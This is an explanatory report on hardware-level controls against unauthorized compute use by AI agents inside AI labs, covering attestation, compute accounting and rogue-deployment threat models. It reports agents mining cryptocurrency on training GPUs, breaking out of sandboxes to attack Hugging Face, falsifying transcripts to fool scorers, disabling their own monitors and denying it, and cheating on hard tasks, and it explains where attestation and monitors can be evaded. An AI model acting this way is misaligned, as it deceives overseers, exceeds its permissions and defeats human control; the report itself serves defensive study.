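# Hardware-level controls against unauthorized compute use by AI agents inside AI labs

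## What counts as unauthorized compute use inside an AI lab

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train and run them on clusters. A cluster is a set of specialized processors, often thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), that share fast networks and storage inside a data center. The cluster usually also holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

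AI agents, as well as employees, now run work on a lab's machines. An agent is a model that works in a loop, writing a command, receiving the result and picking the next step. It commonly has the permissions of the employee who started it, so it can submit computing jobs much as that employee could.

Unauthorized compute use means running work on a lab's chips that no responsible person approved. In *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*, Tyson reported a clear case in which an experimental agent named ROME used training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency during testing. One proposed defense is to build controls into the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) or the physical network, where an agent that can edit ordinary programs is less able to interfere with them. How effective these hardware-level controls could be depends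 on which misuse the lab wants to prevent and where in the data center that misuse would be visible.

### One job, layer by layer

Suppose an employee asks an agent to test a small change to a training recipe, and the test needs 64 GPUs overnight. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, by Buck Shlegeris, describes the machines this request would probably pass through. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they work against their developers.

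The request goes first to a scaffold server, which stores the agent's memory and runs its loop. The scaffold sends the task to an inference server, which holds the weights and produces the model's replies. When a reply proposes an action, such as a shell command, the scaffold forwards it to an execution server, which runs the code. Shlegeris expects even labs that are fairly careless about security to keep these functions on separate computers. So "the machine the agent runs on" could mean any of the three servers, and only the inference server has to hold the agent's weights.

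The lab has the most visibility at the scaffold, which has the task, the reply and the command in readable form. Before executing a command, the scaffold can have a weaker, more trusted model rate the action, then run the command, hold it for a human, or discard it and request another. The weaker model serves as a model monitor, an AI system that reads another model's actions or reasoning and flags misconduct. This is a software control that covers only what passes through the scaffold. Once an approved command has started a long-running program, most of what the program does happens outside the scaffold.

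A test on 64 GPUs will not fit on the agent's own execution machine, so the agent submits it to a scheduler, a program such as Slurm or Kubernetes that matches requests with free machines. The scheduler records an account name, a number of chips and a time limit. It can reject the request, cap the account's chips or cancel the job partway through. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes such controls on OpenAI's research supercomputers, which run Kubernetes with role-based access and use admission policies to govern what may start. However, a scheduler cannot verify that a program does what its label suggests.

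Security testers at NVIDIA found several agents that held individual users' credentials but took requests from any authorized user on the internal network. They recommend matching an agent's permissions to those of the person invoking it. This limits what the agent can do, but someone reading the scheduler's log still can't tell whether the person or the agent submitted a job unless the agent has its own account.

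Next the scheduler starts the program on host machines, which are servers that each carry several GPUs. The host's operating system can list every running process, the files it has open and the chips it occupies, so a job that bypassed the queue can still show up here. An administrator can kill any of these processes. According to OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, the company adds gVisor, software that puts a further barrier between a program and its host, for some higher-risk tasks. However, a person or program with full rights over the machine could falsify what the operating system reports.

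In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-center GPU, already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption and traffic to other chips. Such routine readings are called telemetry. Engineers added these counters for debugging, and software reads them through firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest of three designs for metering a chip whose user wants to deceive. Operators still rely on telemetry. CoreWeave, which rents GPU clusters to AI developers, describes a system that monitors chips, network and host machines for signs of failure and takes a machine out of rotation when a reading crosses a threshold. CoreWeave built it to keep training runs from crashing, but it has the parts a misuse control would need: a continuous reading, a threshold and an automatic response.

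Last, the job's 64 chips exchange data over the network and write their results to storage. Switches can count the traffic between machines. Routers at the edge of the data center can count outgoing traffic, and network staff can cap it or cut it off. Power meters measure the building's electricity use. None of this equipment records what the job is for.

Monitoring closer to the hardware gives the lab less information about a job, but is harder for the job to influence. The lab can read a job's purpose in English at the scaffold, but the machines there run ordinary, editable software. A power meter measures only watts, though the job has little chance to influence it.

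### Hidden jobs, stolen weights and rogue deployments

Three harms recur in discussions of agents on clusters, and they call for different resources.

A hidden job is a training, inference (running a trained model) or other computing task that is missing from the lab's records or falsely described in them. It needs only chips; ROME's mining, for example, involved no theft of weights. Weight exfiltration is the copying of model weights to machines the lab does not control. It requires access to the weights and a way to move a very large file out of the lab, but very little computing. A rogue internal deployment is a model running on the lab's infrastructure without the lab's knowledge, permission or usual safeguards. It needs chips and a model to run on them, but nothing has to leave the lab.

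| Harm | Chips in the lab's data center | Model weights | A way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden job | Yes | Only if the job runs an existing model | No |
| Weight exfiltration | Very few | Yes | Yes |
| Rogue internal deployment | Yes | Yes, directly or through a server that holds them | No |

The categories overlap. A rogue deployment is also a hidden job if it never appears in the scheduler's records or if it runs inside an approved job under a false description. In the second case, the recorded chip-hours match the chip-hours used, so counting them would not reveal the deployment.

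The term "rogue deployment" comes from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, a 2024 post by Shlegeris, which defines it as "a deployment of your model where the safety measures are absent". These are the measures the lab applies to every use of the model, including internal use, such as monitoring and protection of the weights. The definition applies whether the deployment is started by an AI agent, an outside hacker, a senior executive in a power struggle or an employee who skips a safety step out of laziness. Shlegeris calls a rogue deployment external if someone, or the model itself, has taken the weights out of the lab and runs them on other hardware, and internal if the model never leaves.

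The amount of compute involved can vary enormously. At the low end, Shlegeris imagines a model that uses part of a fine-tuning job's approved 100 GPU-hours for something else, and at the high end, one that controls most of a data center without anybody noticing. The low end is the more immediate concern. METR, an independent evaluator with access to four companies' internal models, concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents at those companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment.

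Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, by Ryan Greenblatt, ranks rogue internal deployments as the top threat. It ranks self-exfiltration, a model's theft of its own weights, below both rogue deployments and sabotage of the lab's work, even though a stolen copy can't be recalled. Greenblatt argues that a stolen copy must find its own chips and will probably have far fewer than the lab, so other actors with equally good models would outpace it. It also loses its place inside the company. A model that stays can keep using the lab's chips, and if it also gains broad permissions, it can tamper with experiments and training runs, including the research meant to make later models safe. Greenblatt writes that an AI with roughly a quarter of the compute and the power to alter any job would have "de facto control over the core operations" of the company.

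This ranking compares worst cases. A rogue deployment that gets ten GPUs for an hour has no compute advantage over a stolen copy, though Shlegeris thinks even that much could serve as a foothold for something longer-lasting. Greenblatt calls the viability of a severe rogue deployment "quite unclear" and thinks it most plausible once AI systems run most of a lab's research and people know less about what those systems are doing. The ranking also depends on politics, because it assumes a developer willing to pause for about six months to reduce the risk. If a pause of more than five years were likely, Greenblatt would move self-exfiltration up to second place, because a stolen copy could make such a pause unworkable.

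A lab knows where its own data center is and can turn the whole thing off, at great expense, but it can't do this to a stolen copy. Shlegeris acknowledges this but still suspects that internal deployments are harder to prevent, because a limit on uploads may be enough to catch a file as large as a set of weights. This matters for the choice of controls, because controls on outgoing data alone address only one row of the table.

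### What a hardware-level control can do

In this report, a control is hardware-level if it would not work without some property of the chip, its firmware or the physical network. A cap on outgoing data enforced by a router at the edge of the data center qualifies, but a program that reads an agent's commands does not, even though it runs on a chip. Telemetry is a borderline case because the reading originates in the chip but usually reaches the lab through software on the host.

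Hardware-level controls do four different jobs, which proposals often combine. Attestation identifies machines through a signed report from a chip stating what hardware and software it is running, so a lab can check that a machine is what it should be. Compute accounting measures use by comparing the chip-hours a cluster could supply with the jobs on record, which shows how many hours are unaccounted for. Workload classification uses telemetry to infer what kind of job a chip is running. Other controls stop activity, such as an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a data center in a given time.

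A control that does one of these jobs may be useless for another. Even a perfect count doesn't show what a chip computed during an hour that the records cover. A correct attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that anyone approved that particular use of it. Recognition only raises a suspicion, which a person or an automated system must then act on.

Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms in a similar way, into monitoring (which includes both counting and recognizing), verification and enforcement, and grades how ready each is. Ansari rates the records that cloud companies keep for billing, such as chip-hours, accelerator types and power draw, as deployable now. Tamper-resistant metering on the chip needs years of development, as does a scheme that cuts a GPU to 1 percent of its performance when its license expires. That scheme would be fail-closed, meaning that work stops when the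 control fails. OpenAI's *Control Room* is a fail-closed design that works above the chip. It is a central system that tracks research inference workloads and can halt their output, and the output also stops if Control Room goes down.

### From treaty inspector to lab operator

Most of these proposals are meant to help governments check on AI companies or on each other, rather than to help a lab check on its own AI agents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the owner of a cluster a "Prover", who must declare for each workload whether it is training or inference and which parts of memory will hold the weights and data. Protected system software then checks the required properties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar approach, compute accounting. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets a verifier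 test the registry, partly by re-running some declared jobs, and then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

Such designs must work even though the suspect owns the chips and could take them apart, and they must keep the suspect's secrets from the inspector. They therefore use tamper-proof enclosures, cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether the suspect complied, and neutral data centers for re-running jobs.

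Confidentiality and physical tampering are smaller problems inside a lab than under a treaty, because the operator is checking an agent on its own machines. The operator owns the readings and has no need to hide its workloads from itself. It can re-run a suspicious job or ask the employee under whose name the job ran. An agent with an employee's permissions cannot physically open a server. Ansari points out that the H100's existing security features do not protect the GPU against physical attack. That gap is serious under a treaty but much less so inside a lab.

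Ansari's survey includes a scenario in which companies act on their own, which it calls industry self-regulation. It describes this as the most limited scenario because firms would have to adopt everything voluntarily and could not count on modified chips. But the companies in that scenario are responding to pressure from customers and investors to show good conduct. A lab that wants to know what its own agents are doing has an internal reason to act, and it has full access to the equipment it already runs.

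In another respect the lab's task is harder, because it must detect much smaller uses of compute. Treaty inspectors and regulators look for large training runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. An H100 is rated at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in a number format common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, reaching the threshold takes roughly seven million chip-hours, while a rogue deployment that runs on ten GPUs for an hour uses ten chip-hours. An error in counting chip-hours that a treaty inspector could ignore would hide many such deployments.

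The more serious problem is that agents may write the operator's software. A treaty inspector brings tools that the suspect did not build, but in a lab, the scheduler's settings, the program that collects telemetry and the classifier that interprets it may all contain code written by the same kind of agent they are supposed to monitor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon drive most of the company's security work, including defense against other models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes an AI agent influenced by an attacker, whether a person or another AI system, as a sophisticated actor already inside the target.

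The best reason to want controls below the software is that an agent with an employee's permissions cannot rewrite the reading on a power meter that reports over a separate network. But these controls still depend on a program to compare that reading with the list of approved jobs, and on a person or program to decide whether the difference justifies stopping a cluster. If agents can change the list or the comparison, the lab can miss an unauthorized job even when the meter is accurate.

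## What inspections and incident reports have found

The public evidence on how AI agents behave on a lab's machines comes from one inspection, which METR carried out at four companies in early 2026, and a few incidents that companies have described. Nobody collected this evidence to test hardware-level controls, but it covers what agents tried, what revealed it and how long the lab took to understand what had happened, which is enough to judge which controls might have helped.

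### METR's inspection of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers February 16 to March 16, 2026, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved the non-public details it could include. It assessed companies instead of individual models, in a format it could repeat periodically without waiting for a product launch.

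METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards). For means, METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. For motive, it collected incidents from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. For opportunity, it had the companies' descriptions of their monitoring and one direct test, in which a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic. According to Rob Wiblin in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the researcher found gaps in the monitoring but expected the company to catch sustained unauthorized activity within days or, at most, weeks.

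METR found all three plausible for small rogue deployments, but concluded that agents lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR later wrote that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both limits assume the company is already looking, so they don't establish how long a small deployment would last at a company with no reason to look. A routine hardware check would be most useful in that situation.

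METR counts a deployment as rogue only if its agents run without human knowledge or permission. Shlegeris's definition is broader, and some of OpenAI's October cases may meet only that one.

### What agents could take, and why they might

Wiblin reports that, in METR's assessment, an agent could get roughly as much compute as its human user could, set up machines to run agents on it, and hide this from a user who was not looking closely. An agent working for someone with a 64-GPU quota could therefore take about 64 GPUs, while one working for someone who can submit jobs to a whole cluster could take far more. Scheduler quotas limit the size of a hidden job but don't prevent one that fits within the quota.

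Wiblin describes the likely foothold as enough compute to run about one copy of an existing frontier model. If that copy needed 16 GPUs in a data center of 10,000, it would use 0.16 percent of the chips, too few for an accounting system with a 1 percent error to detect.

Wiblin considers the most important motive in mid-2026 to be the mundane one of getting a task accepted as finished. Training rewards a model for convincing a grader that it has finished, and developers usually give it a limited compute budget for the task, so a model that is about to run out can improve its chances by finding more compute. In one case, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had instructions to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. Opus reasoned that the scorer would check only its output, searched online for a free model and used that instead. It went outside its instructions to replace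 a resource it had run short of, though it took no lab chips.

METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. If that pattern holds, the first hidden job at a lab will probably be small, serve an assigned task and run under a legitimate account, so a lab looking only for a secret takeover of its data center would miss it.

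The evidence on motive comes disproportionately from very hard tasks. Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at one programming task once METR made it hard enough. Companies report much lower rates in their own documents. Wiblin attributes the gap to difficulty, since cheating becomes this common only when a task is very hard or impossible.

METR's reassuring view of larger deployments rests mainly on the agents' weaknesses. Wiblin explains that to spread and stay hidden, a deployment would have to get past cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring, and then survive an investigation that checked whether all those records agreed. Agents in early 2026 made obvious mistakes at this kind of work. Billing records are a crude form of compute accounting, so a basic version of one hardware-level control already helped make a large deployment difficult. But METR did not find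 that the records alone would stop a more careful agent.

### Limits of the inspection

METR describes the exercise as a pilot that it did not design to provide robust accountability. A company could withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether any did. Participants could also redact or anonymize details about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

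METR also depends on good relations with the companies it inspects. It admits that this affected which redactions it contested, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements.

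The lack of comparisons between labs makes it harder to choose controls, because the labs' protections differ. Wiblin reports, for instance, that Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights, while Google DeepMind only planned to introduce such a rule. Readers can't tell from a conclusion that applies to all four companies which arrangements made a rogue deployment harder.

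METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026, but no second Frontier Risk Report had appeared by early December. METR had published narrower work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own August document. Anthropic could veto the review's publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but that assessment examined how much AI speeds up research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

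METR's finding on means is probably the most out of date. METR doubted the robustness of rogue deployments because agents were poor at stealth and strategic judgment, but it expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured in skilled-human hours, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have grown nearly fivefold between the end of METR's inspection window and the estimate's publication on November 20. Those tasks are mostly software work, so the fivefold figure does not apply directly to stealth or strategic judgment.

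### ROME and the mining on training servers

The ROME case is the only incident described here in which a developer reported that an agent diverted its own training GPUs. The episode appears in *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report from the team that built the ROME model for the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal network resources, and others involved traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

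The team compared the times of the alerts with its system telemetry and records of the agent's training episodes. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had started the relevant steps itself, without instructions to do so in any task. The agent had used GPU capacity meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and in another instance it had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine.

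*Let It Flow* does not give the episode's dates, its duration or the number of GPUs involved, so outsiders cannot estimate its scale. It also omits how long the mining went on before the firewall reacted and how long the team spent looking for an intruder. The account is specific enough to take seriously, but it is one developer's description of its own system. It also has a persuasive purpose, because the paper uses it to introduce the team's safety training data.

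Compute accounting might not have helped much here if the GPUs were already assigned to an approved training run, unless somebody also asked why training was slower than it should have been. An egress limit probably wouldn't have been triggered either, because mining sends out little data. Workload classification looks more promising, since mining and model training put different loads on a chip.

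The firewall that caught the agent was an ordinary network control. It helped that the firewall monitored traffic leaving the servers where the agent was running code, and that it checked for suspicious patterns as well as large volumes. The case therefore supports putting a control beyond the agent's reach, but it is weaker evidence that the control must be in the chip.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

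In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises and examined the agents' conduct separately in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents worked in sandboxes, which were supposed to isolate them from the internet and the rest of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and some of those were probably impossible.

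Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave one another messages in a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and they exploited flaws in the same service to reach the internet. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the service. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the automated scorer worked. Between July 11 and July 13, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

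OpenAI's report includes several earlier signals, and its staff had seen some of them well before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | None described |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged network scanning inside the research environment | Staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
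| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the package service under heavy agent traffic | Staff found that agents had administrator control, took the service offline and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity linked to the package service | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and, on July 20, connected its agents to the intrusion |

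OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face, and 55 days after the first successful use of the package service to reach the internet, on May 26. The monitoring tools produced alerts during that time, but the people who investigated them treated each as a limited problem. More sensors on the chips would have sent more alerts to the same people. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July.

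The agents were running inside evaluations that OpenAI had launched, and the machines they attacked at Hugging Face did not belong to OpenAI, so a count of chip-hours would have shown nothing wrong. Attestation might also have failed, because the approved software contained flaws that OpenAI did not know about.

An egress limit sized to stop model weights from leaving would have done little against this attack, which relied on messages, credentials and fairly small files. OpenAI mentions one archive of 16 megabytes and another file of 731 megabytes, both far smaller than a frontier model's weights. A network with no indirect route out would have made a difference, because the sandboxes had no direct internet access but could reach a shared service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI later concluded that blocking the direct route is not enough when indirect routes exist, and it has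 since been narrowing or removing outbound access across its research clusters.

#### Activity on OpenAI's own systems

The same investigation found activity closer to unauthorized compute use. On July 19, agents in one evaluation took control of the machine running their sandbox. In a separate run that day, agents using another internal model obtained administrator rights over a cloud cluster that OpenAI rented and started a highly privileged workload there. Responders shut down six workloads that models had created and removed 22 administrator accounts.

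Those six workloads are the closest the incident came to hidden jobs. In describing the activity against its own infrastructure, OpenAI does not mention diverted GPUs or copied weights, or say how much computing the workloads used. Comparing everything running on the cluster with a list of approved jobs that the cluster's administrators could not edit might have exposed the workloads sooner.

No outside investigator has confirmed this part of the account. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the events of July 19. They also were not asked to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the security compromise extended. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators report no important redactions beyond those they note. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and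 they write that fear of discouraging future invitations affected some of their judgment calls.

The shutdown also took longer than OpenAI first thought. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using the main model's family was off. On July 29, the company shut down another version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI does not describe that version as unauthorized, but the company's list of running models was incomplete for about six days during a company-wide emergency. Attestation and compute accounting are supposed to provide an inventory of which chips hold which models.

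#### Altered transcripts

The transcripts provide the most direct argument for keeping a record that agents cannot tamper with. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained false entries that agents had produced, all small-scale. The entries were meant to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that they were meant to deceive people. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that reach its graders or monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different log from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators.

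A power meter or a network switch would have kept its own record regardless, but not one detailed enough to correct these transcripts.

OpenAI says a software control, the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company is judging its own product in hindsight, but the claim is plausible because many agents wrote openly about cheating and tampering with the evaluation.

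### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases from ordinary engineering work. In the first, on October 3, an agent disabled automatic alerts to the Security team, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A researcher had told the agent not to send messages on Slack, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, adds that the monitor kept recording its findings, but no human received an alert.

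In the second case, an agent removed a program's monitor while moving the program to match a reference version. When the user asked directly whether it had done so, the agent said it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates the removal to October 6, and ABC News gives the same date for the discovery. If both are right, someone noticed within a day. For the October 3 case, the press accounts give neither the first sign of the problem nor how long it took to find. Zorz reports that no automatic system stopped either run, and that neither case received the severity rating that pages the Security team immediately.

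OpenAI disclosed several other cases inside the company that received less publicity but are more relevant to clusters. In these cases, an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring switched off, while the agent itself remained under observation. This comes close to a rogue internal deployment. If a staff member had asked for the deployment, METR's definition would exclude it, but Shlegeris's would include it because the usual safeguards were absent. Neither Zorz nor ABC News reports how many chips the deployments used or how long they ran.

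Three of the four kinds of hardware-level control would have been little help. If the scheduler had recorded the deployments, the chip-hours used would have matched its records. Workload classification would have had little to detect, because a model produces roughly the same power and memory readings whether or not another program is checking its output. Controls on outgoing data would also have helped little, because the two detailed cases did not involve sending large files out of the building.

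Attestation could have made a difference. If a lab refused to release model weights to any machine whose signed report did not show the required monitor, the deployment would fail to start, whatever the agent intended. This matters because OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the behavior, though it suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent in carrying out instructions.

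The weak point of attestation would be the list of approved software. According to Zorz, the agent that removed the monitor also changed the test meant to guarantee monitoring. If agents can edit the approved list in the same way, a deployment with no monitor will pass attestation. OpenAI has responded by tightening the automated review of agents' actions, and it plans to automatically terminate workloads that lack adequate monitoring.

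### Unnoticed incidents and missing rates

An incident becomes public only if the company notices it and then chooses, or is forced, to disclose it. If companies notice half of all incidents and disclose half of those they notice, ten public incidents would mean 40 in total, but if they notice only one in ten and disclose the same share, the total would be 200. The incident reports include neither fraction. The closest thing to an estimate of detection comes from METR's researcher at Anthropic, who expected the company to catch sustained activity within days or weeks, but this was one person's judgment about one company.

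Some misconduct goes unnoticed at first. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed millions of past model runs and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks over the course of one training run, a pattern it had not fully recognized before. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after limited use revealed failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

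Disclosure can also be slow. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as another message board. OpenAI apparently knew about this many months before the public did.

Even a thorough investigation can miss tampering. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their automated search for falsified entries missed those made by the agent that had founded the main message board. The researchers therefore expect that the true share of agents that tampered with transcripts was somewhat higher than 7 percent.

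OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, so the 1,200 on the message board were probably a few percent of the total. That rate applies only to similar conditions. The agents ran on unusually persistent models with reduced safeguards, and many had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, so a lab that used the July figure as its everyday rate could be wrong by a factor of 100.

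Counts from other sources need the same caution. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic and Meta have separately reported agents escaping sandboxes during internal testing. The problem is therefore unlikely to be confined to OpenAI. But the totals cannot be used to rank models or labs, because testers who look hard for misconduct in hacking exercises will find more of it than a company that checks its ordinary coding jobs less closely.

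The most obvious omission from the public record is a case of inconspicuous misuse. ROME's mining produced suspicious network traffic, and the Hugging Face agents overloaded a service and broke into another company. The first alerts came from network or account monitoring, or from a failing service. A small job that stayed within an employee's quota, contacted no outside machine and ended with its assigned task would have triggered none of those alerts. No one reported finding a hidden job through abnormal chip readings or missing chip-hours, perhaps because such jobs are rare or because few labs compare the readings and hours with what they approved.

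## What hardware attestation can and cannot prove

Attestation could block unmonitored deployments like those OpenAI disclosed in October, but how well it would do so depends on what the chip measures and who decides which measurements are acceptable.

### How a chip reports what it is running

Attestation starts at the factory, where the manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for it. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can then confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.

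Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes what happens when the machine powers on. A small program in read-only memory runs first and loads the firmware. The firmware loads the bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts the application. In a measured boot, the machine computes a hash of each piece before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. The chip combines these fingerprints in a protected register:

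new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the next piece)

Software can add to the register in this way but can't set it to a value of its choice. The final value therefore depends on every piece and the order in which they loaded. A program that starts late can't remove the record of an earlier one. Some designs instead hash the initial contents of a protected program's memory.

To check the machine, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number, the measurement and the firmware version. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with a list of approved values. In a lab, the verifier could be a key management service, a server that holds decryption keys and releases them under fixed rules. If both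 checks pass, the service releases the key.

An attestation report alone would not protect a model's weights, because they have to be readable in memory while the model runs, and an administrator could copy them from there. Attestation therefore usually comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. The processor encrypts this memory with a key that never leaves the hardware. Current Intel and AMD server chips can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. With NVIDIA's recent data-center GPUs, the protection also covers the GPU and its link to the main processor.

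### Releasing a key for model weights

Suppose a lab stores a model's weights only in encrypted form, and staff have approved one inference program to use them. The program loads the model, accepts prompts and sends a copy of every exchange to a model monitor. The program's measurement, which begins 7f3a, is on the approved list. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, gives a reference design for the next steps.

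1. The program starts inside a TEE and copies in the encrypted weights, which are useless without the key.
2. It creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and obtains a signed report that includes the public one.
3. It sends the report to the key management service.
4. The service checks the signature and the measurement, encrypts the weights' key so that only the temporary private key can open it, and sends it back.
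5. The program opens the reply, decrypts the weights inside the TEE and begins to serve the model.

Software elsewhere on the host can intercept the reply in step 4 but cannot open it.

Now suppose an agent writes its own inference program, without the monitor, and launches it with an employee's permissions. The scheduler may accept the job, and the program may even obtain the encrypted weights. But its measurement begins c290, which is not on the list, so the service does not release the key. Administrator rights on the host would not help the agent, because it can't change the measurement in the report without invalidating the chip's signature. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging use of the service so the lab can investigate suspicious requests.

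If the agent instead leaves the approved program unchanged and sends it prompts for a project that nobody at the lab assigned, the measurement still begins with 7f3a. The program already has the key, so the model responds. The report is accurate even though the use is unauthorized. The monitor may flag the conversation, but it is a software control, and attestation has only ensured that it was part of the program at launch.

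The main limit of attestation is that it identifies the code on a machine but not the purpose of a job or the authority behind it. A lab can build an authorization check into the code. Gloria Z describes inference software that accepts a request only with a signature from a separate authorization system, and attestation could show that this check is present. The protection then depends on how that system issues signatures. If an agent works under an employee's account, the system will probably sign for the agent just as it would for the employee.

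Attestation is harder to apply to research jobs than to inference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect one well-designed loading program to serve many models and need few changes, so the list of approved measurements can stay short. Research code, however, may change many times a day. If a lab measures only its standard training software, approved and unapproved experiments will produce the same measurement. Measuring every script as well would require a new entry on the list after every edit, and staff would probably stop reading what they approve.

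#### Gaps in the measurement

A measurement covers only what the designers chose to include. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service in which the security firm Trail of Bits emphasized incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities. Settings supplied at start-up can change what a program does without changing its hash. If one of those settings turned the monitor on or off, a lab would receive the same attestation report either way.

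An attestation report describes the machine at launch, and a flaw in the kernel could let someone alter the software later. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a survey of security for AI on small devices, concludes that attestation cannot guarantee future behavior. A design by the company Tinfoil partly addresses this by including the configuration file in the launch measurement and first running a small program to enforce that configuration.

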